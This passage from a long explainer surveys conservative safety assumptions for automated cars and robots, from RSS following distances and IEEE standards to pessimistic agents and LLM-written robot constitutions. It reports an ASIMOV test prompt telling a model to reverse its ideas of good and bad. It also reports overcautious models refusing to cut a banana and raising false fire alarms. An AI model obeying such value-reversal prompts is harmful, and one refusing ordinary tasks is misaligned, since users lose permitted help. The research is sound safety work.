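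Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap at 20 m/s, one lane carries about 2,670 cars an hour with a gap of 22.0 m and about 1,590 with a gap of 40.4 m. If manufacturers can assure only 4 m/s² of braking instead of 6, the lane therefore carries 40% fewer cars.

An engineer who won't assume any limit on the front vehicle's braking must treat that vehicle as already stopped. The gap is then 65.4 m, and the lane carries about 1,020 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this case to explain why the assumed values can't simply be as cautious as possible. A higher braking limit B is less likely to be exceeded by a real driver, but it makes driving so defensive that traffic can't flow normally.

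Other drivers may also pull into a long gap, which forces the automated car to brake and open up a new one. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models aggressive drivers who exploit automated cars in this way. In the model, the loss of road capacity rises from about 1% when each cut-in disturbs traffic for 5 seconds to about 9% when the disturbance lasts 25 seconds. The paper does not test RSS settings, so engineers can't use it to calculate how much capacity a shorter gap would recover.

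A conservative bound can limit a car's use of remote computing instead of taking up more road space. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) studied cars that offload some computing to a remote server, which saves energy but adds wireless delay. Suppose the response time is 0.5 s on board and 1 s through the server, and switching back takes 0.1 s. In the running example, the car needs a gap of 56.5 m if it responds through the server and 43.5 m if it switches back first. Under their method, the car may use the server freely when the gap is longer than 56.5 m. Between the two distances, it prepares its own computer to take over. Below 43.5 m, it switches back and brakes. The car follows at the shorter distance when traffic requires it, but then uses the server less.

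### Ice, slopes and other people's brakes

RSS reduces the state of the road and both vehicles to a few numbers, and Koopman and colleagues examined how hard those numbers are to determine. The vehicle ahead may have better tyres or brakes than the ones fitted at the factory. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip for steering, which leaves less for braking.

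A slope makes a large difference when the road is slippery. On level snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car can brake at about 2 m/s². On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels half of that deceleration, and the minimum gap in the running example rises from 95.5 m to more than 200 m. If the friction coefficient is 0.1, the car can't slow down on that slope at all, so no following distance is long enough.

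These distances assume that the vehicle ahead still has good grip and brakes at 8 m/s². If snow limits both vehicles to 2 m/s², the gap need only be 20.5 m, half of what the original figures require. The danger therefore comes from a difference in grip. Koopman and colleagues describe how this could happen on a single stretch of road, when the vehicle ahead brakes on cleared tyre tracks and the rear car, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. They calculated that a car travelling at 25 m/s on ice behind a vehicle on a good surface would need a gap of more than half a kilometre. Nobody would accept that gap on a dry summer day, when it would add almost no protection.

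They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, called micro-operational design domains. One region might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. Engineers calculate the following distance needed for the worst case in each region, and the car uses the distance for the region it estimates it is in. The RSS proof still holds within each region, but safety now also depends on the car identifying its region correctly. If it misclassifies ice as wet asphalt, it will follow too closely.

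Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, tested a similar idea in a driving simulator. An AI model classified the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the camera image. The software then adjusted the assumed friction and lengthened the gap to the vehicle ahead in poor visibility. With these adjusted limits, the car safely completed all 54 runs in which the vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop. With limits fixed for a dry road in clear daylight, it completed 81.5% of its runs, and only half of those on snow.

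The car with fixed limits mostly failed by leaving its lane, because it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed. It rarely failed by stopping too close, because the fixed gap was usually long enough, so a longer following distance alone would have prevented few of these failures. Yang and colleagues trained their model on images from the same simulator, which raised the share of test images with all four labels correct from 42.5% to 98.3%. Real roads have more kinds of surface than the simulator's three, so the model may misidentify the surface more often there.

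### What counts as reasonably foreseeable?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the RSS values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. Standards bodies have so far decided which quantities need values but have not set the values. The main example is the *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), known as IEEE 2846 and published by IEEE, an international engineering association.

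When a car follows another road user, the standard requires one assumption, an upper limit on how hard that road user brakes. The standard gives this limit only as a symbol, and the designer chooses its value. The value should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which an overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

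This definition excludes impossible behavior but sets no minimum rate. If one driver in a million brakes at 12 m/s², that is possible and can be measured with enough data. A cautious company could include it, while a less cautious one could argue that the rate isn't credible. German regulations allowed automated lane-keeping systems to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With this value, the gap in the running example is 45.4 m.

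IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024, published in 2025) covers ways to find values that suit the context, update them as a situation develops, and check them by examining how the resulting model performs. A designer could use it to justify a lower B on a wet road, but would still have to decide how rare an event must be before the car can ignore it.

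*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the method of IEEE 2846 to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen. It sets each limit at the highest value observed. Even if all 1,124 recorded vehicles had been braking in front of another car, by the rule of three as many as one driver in 375 could still brake harder than the limit.

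Some of their limits are based on far fewer cases. In 73 encounters with cyclists travelling alongside a car, the highest sideways speed towards the car was 0.0 m/s. A designer who adopted that figure would be assuming that cyclists never drift towards a car. The maximum from a small sample often underestimates the true worst case, and more data can raise it but never lower it.

The *May 2026 Status Report* (IEEE ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group, 2026) lists among the latest publications an amendment to IEEE 2846 that adds lane changes and more types of road user. The group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies know the most about driving data, but they also gain from shorter gaps and faster journeys, which is a good reason for them to publish the values they choose. The standard doesn't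 cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE states that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### How caution compounds

An engineer unsure of three inputs may choose a cautious value for each. Suppose each input has a 5% chance of exceeding its cautious value, and the inputs are independent. All three then exceed their cautious values in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of cases, or one in 8,000.

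The final result is not quite as cautious as this, because the true value can exceed it when one input is extreme and the other two are ordinary. If the engineer multiplies the inputs together, and their logarithms follow equally wide bell curves, the true value exceeds the result in about one case in 460. That is still 23 times as strict as the one case in 20 the engineer intended.

In the following-distance example, the rear car needs a gap of 22.0 m if its assured braking is 6 m/s². Lowering that braking to 4 m/s² alone adds 18.4 m. Raising the front car's braking from 8 to 10 m/s² alone adds 5 m, and doubling the response time alone adds 14.3 m. Each change might seem reasonable to the person responsible for that input, but together they raise the gap to 61.5 m and reduce the lane's capacity from about 2,670 cars an hour to about 1,080.

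The three inputs may not be independent. Heavy rain, for example, can weaken the brakes and also delay recognition of the vehicle ahead. A common cause could push all three inputs past their limits together in as many as 5% of cases, and the cautious gap would be justified in those cases. Engineers should therefore look for common causes before they relax any of the values.

The overestimate grows faster in the kitchen robot's risk value, because its cautious inputs are multiplied together. For a bowl touching the plate, Ertle's cautious inputs gave 0.184, but the experts' mean likelihood and the average severity of a fire would give 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003. The robot also assumes that the plate is hot. If the plate is hot one time in ten, the average risk value falls to 0.0003, and the robot's 0.184 is about 600 times as high.

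Britain's nuclear industry has met this problem in its safety cases, the documents used to argue that a plant is safe. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) gives the example of an accident that releases radioactive material into the air. If an analyst makes each of three inputs ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose to a worker is 1,000 times too high.

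The guide warns that too much conservatism can make a plant more dangerous. Inspecting extra safety equipment may expose workers to more radiation than the equipment prevents. A complicated safety case can delay the dismantling of an old plant, so the hazard stays there longer. In one plant, designers fitted a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid with four cooling coils. These cooled it too much, so the operators took two out of service. A later review found that a disused coil could have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out past the shielding when someone reconnected the coil.

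Overestimates also distort comparisons between risks. Suppose a kitchen robot must choose between a route past the hob, whose risk value is 600 times too high, and a route past a toddler, whose risk value is about right. It may pass the toddler even if the route past the hob is safer. A robot that compares risks therefore needs them all overestimated by the same factor, which is harder than making each estimate high.

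For calculations that multiply several inputs, the Safety Case Forum recommends using cautious values (ones that the true value exceeds about 5% of the time) for typically two of the inputs and averages for the rest. It also advises analysts to state every cautious assumption. Otherwise, people may cite the same safety margin in response to one new problem after another until it is used up.

### When every path looks unsafe

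Enough caution can leave a robot with no acceptable action. Suppose a robot has to cross a hallway, and a person 4 m away can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction. After one second, the person could be anywhere within 1.5 m of their starting point. After three seconds, that radius grows to 4.5 m, which covers the whole width of the hallway and the robot's position. A planner that rejects any action with a chance of contact has to reject every path, and also standing still.

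Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person's movement would not solve it. In a dense crowd, people's paths may leave no room for a robot unless the planner accounts for people stepping aside for one another.

One remedy is to predict that others will cooperate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about changing lanes. A car that waits for a gap so large that nobody behind has to slow down may block traffic, so it has to rely on other drivers to make room, with the risk that one of them won't.

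A planner can also commit to a shorter motion at a time. In the hallway, the person can't get within 2.5 m of the robot's starting point during the first second. The robot can safely move a little, sense again and replan, provided that it can always stop before it reaches the area where the person might be. The engineer must then accept that a person may walk into a stationary robot. RSS handles such cases by determining who is responsible for a collision rather than whether one is possible.

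Context can rule out some of the worst cases. Koopman and colleagues point out that if a car treated every parked vehicle as certain to be hiding a child about to run out, there would be gridlock 24 hours a day. They suggest a low expectation of children in the middle of the night, a higher one when children are nearby, and a very high one when a ball rolls into the street. Relying on context can cause the car to miss a hazard, as an exception to a safety principle can, because a child may run out without a ball.

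Waiting helps if the danger will pass, as it did for the agent in the arcade game, but not if the robot has to act before it can find out whether acting is safe.

### Caution only where a mistake is permanent

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, using a simulated robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. In one mission, a broken module has disabled a power unit, and the only spare in storage turns out to be unusable. The robot could take a module from a working unit, but removing it while the power is on permanently damages the connector. The robot therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

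A general-purpose AI model acts as the planner and proposes actions. Separate software decides whether the robot may carry them out. Every action has conditions, such as "the destination is empty", and the software records each condition as true, false or undecided. It changes these entries only after a measurement, and ignores what the planner or the inventory claims. Huang and colleagues compared three rules for acting on undecided conditions:

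| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | Verify every condition | Verify every condition |
| FF-Replan | Go ahead unless a condition is known to be false | Go ahead unless a condition is known to be false |
| AKR, their own rule | Go ahead unless a condition is known to be false, but try each guess only once | Verify every condition |

Asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR) treats the two kinds of action differently because mistakes about them have different consequences. If the robot reaches for a spare part that isn't there, it loses some time and learns that the shelf is empty. If it removes the wrong module, nobody at the base can repair the connector.

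Huang and colleagues proved that under AKR the robot never starts an irreversible action while one of its conditions is false, no matter how bad the planner's proposals are or how many inventory entries are wrong. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing else changes between the last reading and the action. Engineers must also have listed the right conditions. When the robot can no longer verify a condition in time, or operators on Earth refuse permission, it stops and reports which action is blocked. Huang and colleagues call this a *certified hold*, because they can prove that no rule relying only on verified knowledge could let the robot carry out that action during the rest of the mission.

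They tested the rules in two ways. In a simplified simulation, they ran thousands of trials with faulty plans and false records. In a detailed simulation of the rover, the AI model planned nine of the harder missions three times under each rule:

| | K-replanner | FF-Replan | AKR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified trials with a hazardous action, measurements correct | 0% | about 7% | 0% |
| Rover missions completed | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
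| Median mission time | 1,098 s | 801 s | 991 s |

AKR took no hazardous actions in 21,000 simplified trials, but these trials were designed to meet the assumptions of the proof, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows the rule. The rover runs are a harder test because the AI model made its own mistakes. Across the 58 runs with AKR, the model proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided conditions, and the experimenters inserted four more. The software held back all 23. Under FF-Replan, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, it delivered cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot could not pick it up.

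On that delivery, the safer method, AKR, also completed the task more often, in five of seven attempts compared with two of nine under FF-Replan. The check that would have prevented the mistake usually took 5.7 seconds.

Verifying everything was no safer than AKR, and it sometimes left the robot stuck. The robot needs an empty gripper to identify an item by its serial number. If it is holding something, it has to put that down first, and K-replanner requires it to verify that the shelf is free. But checking the shelf may also require an empty gripper. Huang and colleagues examined 30 situations from trials that had stalled and found no valid plan in 29 of them. Under AKR, the robot may try the shelf, because a failed attempt does no permanent damage.

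AKR still takes longer than FF-Replan. In a delivery where the inventory listed three items with their locations swapped, the median run took 1,177 s under AKR and 412 s under FF-Replan. The missing check took only 5.7 s, but the robot had already picked up the cargo, and putting it back, reading the label and picking it up again took about eight minutes. The mission times also exclude the AI model's computation time, which had a median of 744 s per run under AKR.

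The alternative used on spacecraft is to follow procedures that engineers have tested in advance. On seven missions with unforeseen faults or obstacles, two systems that followed such procedures completed none, while the robot completed 20 of 21 runs under AKR. After engineers rewrote the procedures for six of these missions, one system completed four of them and the other completed all six. Fixed procedures were much faster at routine deliveries, with medians of 464 s and 471 s, compared with 1,201 s under AKR.

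The guarantee depends on how accurate the sensors are. In the rover simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong. In the simplified trials, no hazardous actions occurred in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, but there were two in 1,000 trials at 5% and four at 10%. Huang and colleagues drew these errors independently. If a shadow misled several sensors at once, hazardous actions could be more frequent.

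The guarantee also depends on which actions engineers label as reversible. They labeled picking up an item as reversible because the robot can normally put it back. But the robot dropped items ten times in 196 pick-and-place actions, and five AKR runs failed because an item ended up where the robot could not reach it.

The kitchen robot has a similar problem, because putting a plastic bowl on the hob looks reversible. The robot can pick the bowl up again, but it can't restore it if it melts. An engineer using AKR would have to label this action as irreversible and make the robot verify that the hob is cold. That check covers only the moment when the robot lets go, so Ertle's assumption that the hob is always hot is still the safer rule for anything the robot leaves there.

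## What happens when a hazard is missing from the rules or misperceived?

A kitchen robot can apply "keep plastic away from heat sources" only if it recognises both the plastic and the heat source. Ertle and colleagues assumed in 2010 that nothing was faulty and that the robot's description of its surroundings was complete.

Assuming that nothing is faulty means ignoring recognition errors, such as software mistaking a hob for a worktop. The robot may also have no information about a hazard, such as a hot plate under a tea towel, and the assumption of completeness rules this out. Even if both assumptions hold, the robot may need a principle that nobody has written. It may correctly recognise bleach and an acidic cleaner and still mix them, because it has no rule about chlorine gas.

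### Perception errors set a minimum risk

*Show, Don't Tell (2026)* describes two common failures in a robot sorting unfamiliar objects. Its detector missed objects or confused one with another. Either failure can prevent a safety principle from being applied. If the hob is missing from the robot's list of objects, the robot has no pair to check, and if it mistakes a plastic bowl for a ceramic one, it wrongly judges the principle's premise to be false.

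Suppose a robot fails to recognise a hot plate in 2% of placements, and an unrecognised plate leads to a fire one time in ten. Then

fire risk per placement = risk from recognised plates + 0.02 × 0.1

The second term is 0.002, or about two fires a year at three placements a day. A stricter principle reduces only the first term. An engineer can widen the clearance from 15 cm to 50 cm, but the robot won't measure its distance from a plate it hasn't recognised. Assuming that every hob is hot doesn't help either, because the robot must still recognise the hob.

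The risk budget worked out earlier allowed one fire in about 22 million placements, so the robot could miss a hot plate only once in 2.2 million. A second camera with the same error rate would reduce the misses from 2% to 0.04% if the two cameras failed independently. But if steam blinds both cameras in 0.5% of placements, the risk of fire can't fall below one in 2,000 placements, however well the cameras work the rest of the time.

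Ertle's simulation with the watering can partly deals with confusion by weighting each possible identity by its probability. The method can't do this for an object the detector has missed, because that object has no entry in the list.

### Treating unknown objects as dangerous

The robot above can treat anything it can't identify as both plastic and a heat source. In 1,000 placements, it fails to recognise 20 hot plates. Suppose that in 15 of these it sees an object but can't tell what it is, and in the other five it sees nothing or confidently misidentifies the plate. Treating unidentified objects as dangerous removes the first 15 misses, which reduces the expected number of fires from 2 to 0.5.

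But the robot will also fail to identify harmless objects. If this happens in 100 of the 1,000 placements, the robot makes 100 unnecessary detours to prevent 1.5 fires. Most householders would accept that, though they might not if the hot plates it failed to identify were much rarer. An engineer can adjust this balance by changing how confident the robot must be before it accepts an identification. A stricter requirement makes the robot label more objects "unknown" instead of misidentifying them, but it also causes more unnecessary detours.

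Ertle suggests that the robot could ask the user about an unknown object. Once the user has explained that the black disc is a cake stand, the robot no longer needs to avoid it. However, a wrong answer can lead the robot to treat a real hazard as harmless.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A situation can also be new even if the robot recognises every object in it. Ertle and colleagues proposed an indicator of the robot's "level of familiarity", which would show when it had entered a new environment or begun an unknown task, but they left developing it to later work.

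In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built such an indicator for a humanoid robot. Their software learns from simulations how the robot's internal readings, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, normally change over time. Fifty times a second, it compares the actual readings with its predictions. It raises an alarm if any one reading is much more surprising than it was during a few minutes of normal operation, or if the readings are unusually surprising on average.

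The tests covered 15 normal runs and 63 abnormal ones, which included pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor failures. With an added check for readings outside their normal range, the software detected 56 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in the normal ones. None of the three other detectors tested on all the runs detected more than 18 of the abnormal runs.

One of the 15 normal runs set off a false alarm, but 15 runs are too few to measure the rate well, and the true rate could be as high as 28%. Even at the observed rate, if only one run in 100 were abnormal, about seven in eight alarms would be false. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that a setting with fewer false alarms can delay detection or miss problems.

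Their detector also monitors the robot's body rather than the kitchen. If the robot gently set a plastic bowl on a hot plate, its joint readings would still be normal.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses unfamiliar consequences instead. The robot predicts the results of its actions with a learned model, which can be wrong about events outside its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the training data didn't cover, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

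To detect such errors, Seo and colleagues trained several predictors on the same data. Where these disagree strongly, the robot treats the outcome as a failure and chooses another action. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran the test from 1,000 starting positions:

| Safety filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
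|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known hazards and unfamiliar outcomes | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Avoiding unfamiliar outcomes cut failures by a third compared with avoiding only known hazards, but the filter overrode five times as many actions and left more tasks unfinished. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as unfamiliar reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of the tasks unfinished.

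Seo and colleagues use recordings of familiar situations to set the level of disagreement that counts as unfamiliar. They choose a level that familiar outcomes rarely exceed, which limits false alarms. A similar limit on missed hazards would be more useful for a conservative robot, but they can't guarantee one because they have no examples of situations nobody has recorded.

In *Adapting by Analogy (2025)*, the robot compares its view with its training data and, if the match is poor, asks an expert which familiar objects the new ones correspond to. For example, an expert could tell a kitchen robot to treat an induction hob like a ceramic one. But a familiar situation can still be dangerous. If the training data include many bowls on cold hobs, a bowl on a hot one may look ordinary, and the robot may not ask for help.

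### Updates and learning in operation

Ertle describes two ways to add a missing principle after the robot has been sold. The manufacturer's safety engineers can study the new hazard, write a principle and send it to the robots as an update. Alternatively, the robot can change its own principles by learning during operation. An update takes longer, but engineers can check it first, and a principle written after an incident in one kitchen can then protect every other household. A robot that learns can respond sooner, but a user may teach it something without foreseeing the consequences.

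Ertle thinks a combination is the most practical. The robots would report gaps and contradictions to a central office, which would examine them and arrange updates. The office would also have to protect the system against tampering, since a false report could weaken a principle in every home.

A robot that can neither learn nor receive updates will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions recur. Its existing principles may also make a new hazard worse. For example, a robot that moves a plastic bottle of drain cleaner away from the hob may put it on a low shelf where a toddler can reach it. Ertle therefore accepts that a robot with safety principles may handle an unforeseen hazard no better than a robot without them, or worse.

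A more basic problem with learning by trial is that the robot must meet a danger first. Some researchers have proposed that a robot explore in small steps from situations it knows to be safe, with a backup plan for retreating from hazardous ones. Ertle objects that this works only if the robot always passes through a hazardous situation before an accident. A robot that tips a watering can over a power plug may go from safety to an electric shock in one action.

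### Learning by falling off a cliff

Ertle tested how quickly a *reinforcement learning* agent adapts when its surroundings become more dangerous. Such an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most reward. In the experiment, the agent had to cross a simulated grid without entering the squares that represented a cliff. It lost 1 point for each step and 500 for a fall.

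The cliff covered one square for the first 500 attempts. Ertle then extended it for 1,500 attempts and again for another 3,000, leaving the agent only one square to pass through. The fewest points the agent could lose in reaching the goal rose from 4 to 22 and then 42. Nothing warned the agent of these changes, so it could discover the new danger only by falling.

To compare the phases fairly, Ertle divided the falls by the probability that an agent moving at random would have fallen within the same number of steps. A score of 0 means no falls, and a score of about 1 means the agent is no safer than one moving at random. In the last phase, an agent taking 200 random steps would almost certainly fall, and its chance of reaching the goal would be about seven in a trillion.

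Ertle combined two standard learning algorithms with five strategies for deciding when to try something new. Most combinations soon found a path without falls when their settings were well chosen, even after the cliff grew, but several kept falling throughout the experiment when their settings were poor. The simplest strategy takes a random action with a fixed probability. It did best when that probability was zero. At its worst setting, half of its actions were random, so it could walk off the edge however much it had learned. A strategy that adjusts its own exploration needed no such setting. It learned more slowly than the well-tuned strategies but eventually stopped falling.

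With every combination, the robot fell several times before it learned a safe path, so Ertle advises against using them as they are where accidents matter. But many did much better than random movement. Ertle concludes that learning could still help a robot that has no suitable plan for a new danger, provided that it receives some signal that it is in danger. For example, a press of the emergency stop button could count as a large penalty. If someone is there to press it, the robot could learn from that warning instead of from an accident such as a fire.

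### Learning danger from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot a dangerous situation without letting the accident happen. Ertle and colleagues tested this with two household tasks. In ironing, the danger was an iron standing still on the board, and in stacking, it was a narrow object placed upright on top of another, where it might fall.

The demonstrator wore a camera on their head, handled objects with printed markers and pressed a key whenever the situation was risky. About ten times a second, the software recorded 14 measurements of the objects' relative positions, angles and speeds. Three demonstrations of each task, lasting about two minutes each, provided 3,633 examples for ironing and 3,184 for stacking. About a fifth of them were risky. The researchers then trained three kinds of program to recognise the risky moments and tested them on a fourth demonstration:

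| Share of risky moments recognised | Ironing | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 85% | 61% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 79% | 62% |
| Radial basis function network | 88% | 44% |

The decision tree missed 15% of the risky moments in ironing and 39% in stacking, and about a quarter of its warnings in each task were false. More demonstrations did not always help, as the tree recognised 75% of the risky moments after two stacking demonstrations but only 61% after three. The examples are successive moments in a video, so some misses may just be warnings that came slightly late.

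These results are too poor for a robot to rely on alone, but Ertle favours the decision tree because an engineer can read and correct it. The ironing tree had learned sensible conditions, such as classing the iron as safe if it was moving fast enough, standing upright or resting in its holder. It also contained a leftover condition on another angle, which an engineer could remove.

The demonstrator has to show the limits of the danger from every side, because the program can't learn about cases it hasn't seen. Ertle recommends this method mainly for drafting safety rules during development, with engineers checking the result. After the robot is sold, he would consider it only for tasks where a mistake has minor consequences.

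### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked whether a learning agent could avoid dangers that nobody had described or demonstrated. Their theoretical agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. A mentor, such as a person, can choose an action for it.

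The agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and prefers the plan for which this worst case is best. Suppose a kitchen robot finds a new black glass surface and estimates these rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the surface might be | Probability | Put the bowl there | Carry it to the old worktop |
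|---|---|---|---|
| A worktop | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A hob | 25% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A fragile screen | 5% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximised its average reward would use the new surface, which averages 0.655 against 0.6 for the old worktop. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers both the worktop and hob models, whose combined probability is 95%. The worst case is 0.1 for the new surface and 0.6 for the old worktop, so the agent carries the bowl to the old one. With β at 0.6, it would consider only the most probable model and use the new surface.

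To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It asks the mentor to act if

mentor's expected reward > agent's worst-case reward + a random positive number

The agent also asks the mentor when its own worst-case reward is zero. Suppose the mentor's expected reward is 0.85 and the random number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then asks with a probability of 12.5%, the chance that the random number is below 0.25. In an unfamiliar situation, the worst case is often bad while the mentor may still do well, so the agent is more likely to ask.

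Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. For example, it probably won't cause a house fire unless the mentor has already caused one.

The proof uses an imaginary model for each such event, which matches the real world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough for the agent to include the model, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Engineers don't have to define an event such as a fire, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to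 represent.

The proof gives a limit on the risk:

probability of causing the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the imaginary model divided by w. If w and c are both 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can help by making the true model more probable before the agent begins to act.

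The protection applies only to unprecedented events. If the mentor has already left a plastic bowl on a hot plate, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same. All the results also require one of the agent's models to be the true model of the world. This is a weaker form of the completeness assumption, since any number of the other models may be wrong.

Nobody can run the agent in a real kitchen, because the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. In an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) warned that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantees. He also had doubts about how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust it.

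In a comment on that post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. This doesn't contradict the proof that requests for help eventually become rare, because the proof doesn't limit how long that takes. A kitchen robot could satisfy the theorem and still ask about every bowl for its entire working life.

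## Can language models write the rules and judge the hazards?

Ertle's method depends on people to enter everyday facts by hand, such as that plastic bowls melt and that hobs stay hot. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, already contains much of this knowledge and can apply it to objects no engineer has listed, such as a toaster or a cake stand.

Language models also remove an old obstacle to giving robots rules, because a robot controlled by a language model can take its rules in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

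A model could do four jobs for the kitchen robot: propose hazards, translate a rule into a formal constraint, plan under that constraint, and estimate a risk value. Each job needs separate evidence that the model can do it, because a model that lists melting plastic as a hazard may still write a formula that lets the robot put the plastic bowl beside the hob.

### Proposing hazards

At its best, GPT-4o found almost every constraint in Brunke and colleagues' scenes, but it also produced many false ones. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy in choosing the most likely injury from four options.

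A kitchen robot has a harder task because it has to look at the room instead of reading a description, and it doesn't get four options to choose from. With short videos instead of text, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. The models were also worse at judging actions, which matters more for planning. The best scored 74% on whether an action was safe and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be after it.

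Models also raise false alarms. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), GPT-4o recognised every hazard to people but was right in only 44% of cases without a hazard. In one harmless lighting task, it predicted a fire in 88 of 100 attempts. The robot still completed the task safely every time, so a wrong hazard label does not always lead to a bad plan. A plan may also fail to deal with a hazard that the model labelled correctly.

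When a language model helps fill in a hazard matrix during design, an engineer can delete its false alarms before the robot is sold, whereas a model running on the robot would raise them in every customer's kitchen. Even during design, the engineer should not let the model mark a cell as safe without review.

A design office can also use the largest models, while a robot may only be able to run a small one. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports that accuracy at identifying hazards rose from 6.6% to 23.4% when the model grew from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

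### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models to write sets of rules, which they call *constitutions*. They begin with an ordinary picture from a home or office. A model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes harmful and harmless instructions for the new scene, and rules against the harmful ones. For a picture with an added chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

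To merge thousands of such rules, a program adds each one only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. In a further step called *auto-amending*, a model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats.

The robot's model then receives the constitution as plain text along with each question. In one example, the instruction was to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation, cited the fire hazard and proposed turning the stove off first.

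The group's benchmark, ASIMOV, measures how often a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. The rules come only from images, but the questions also come from hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. In a second condition, the prompt tells the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution:

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
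|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two-line "Good Person" constitution, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The long constitution had the best average, 84.3%, but that figure overstates how useful it would be in an ordinary kitchen. In the normal condition, it beat having no constitution by only about four percentage points, and the two-line version did slightly better. The long constitution's main advantage is that it still works when the model's own values are wrong, because a specific rule leaves less to interpretation.

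At 87.7% agreement, the model still answers about one question in eight wrongly. In a live demonstration, it objected to cutting a banana because it classed the fruit as a fragile item. It cited rule 35, so an engineer could find and amend that rule. Reviewing all the rules in advance would take much longer, since they total 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues advise people to review any constitution carefully before using it, and they intend their own only for research.

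### Two wrong translations of the bowl rule

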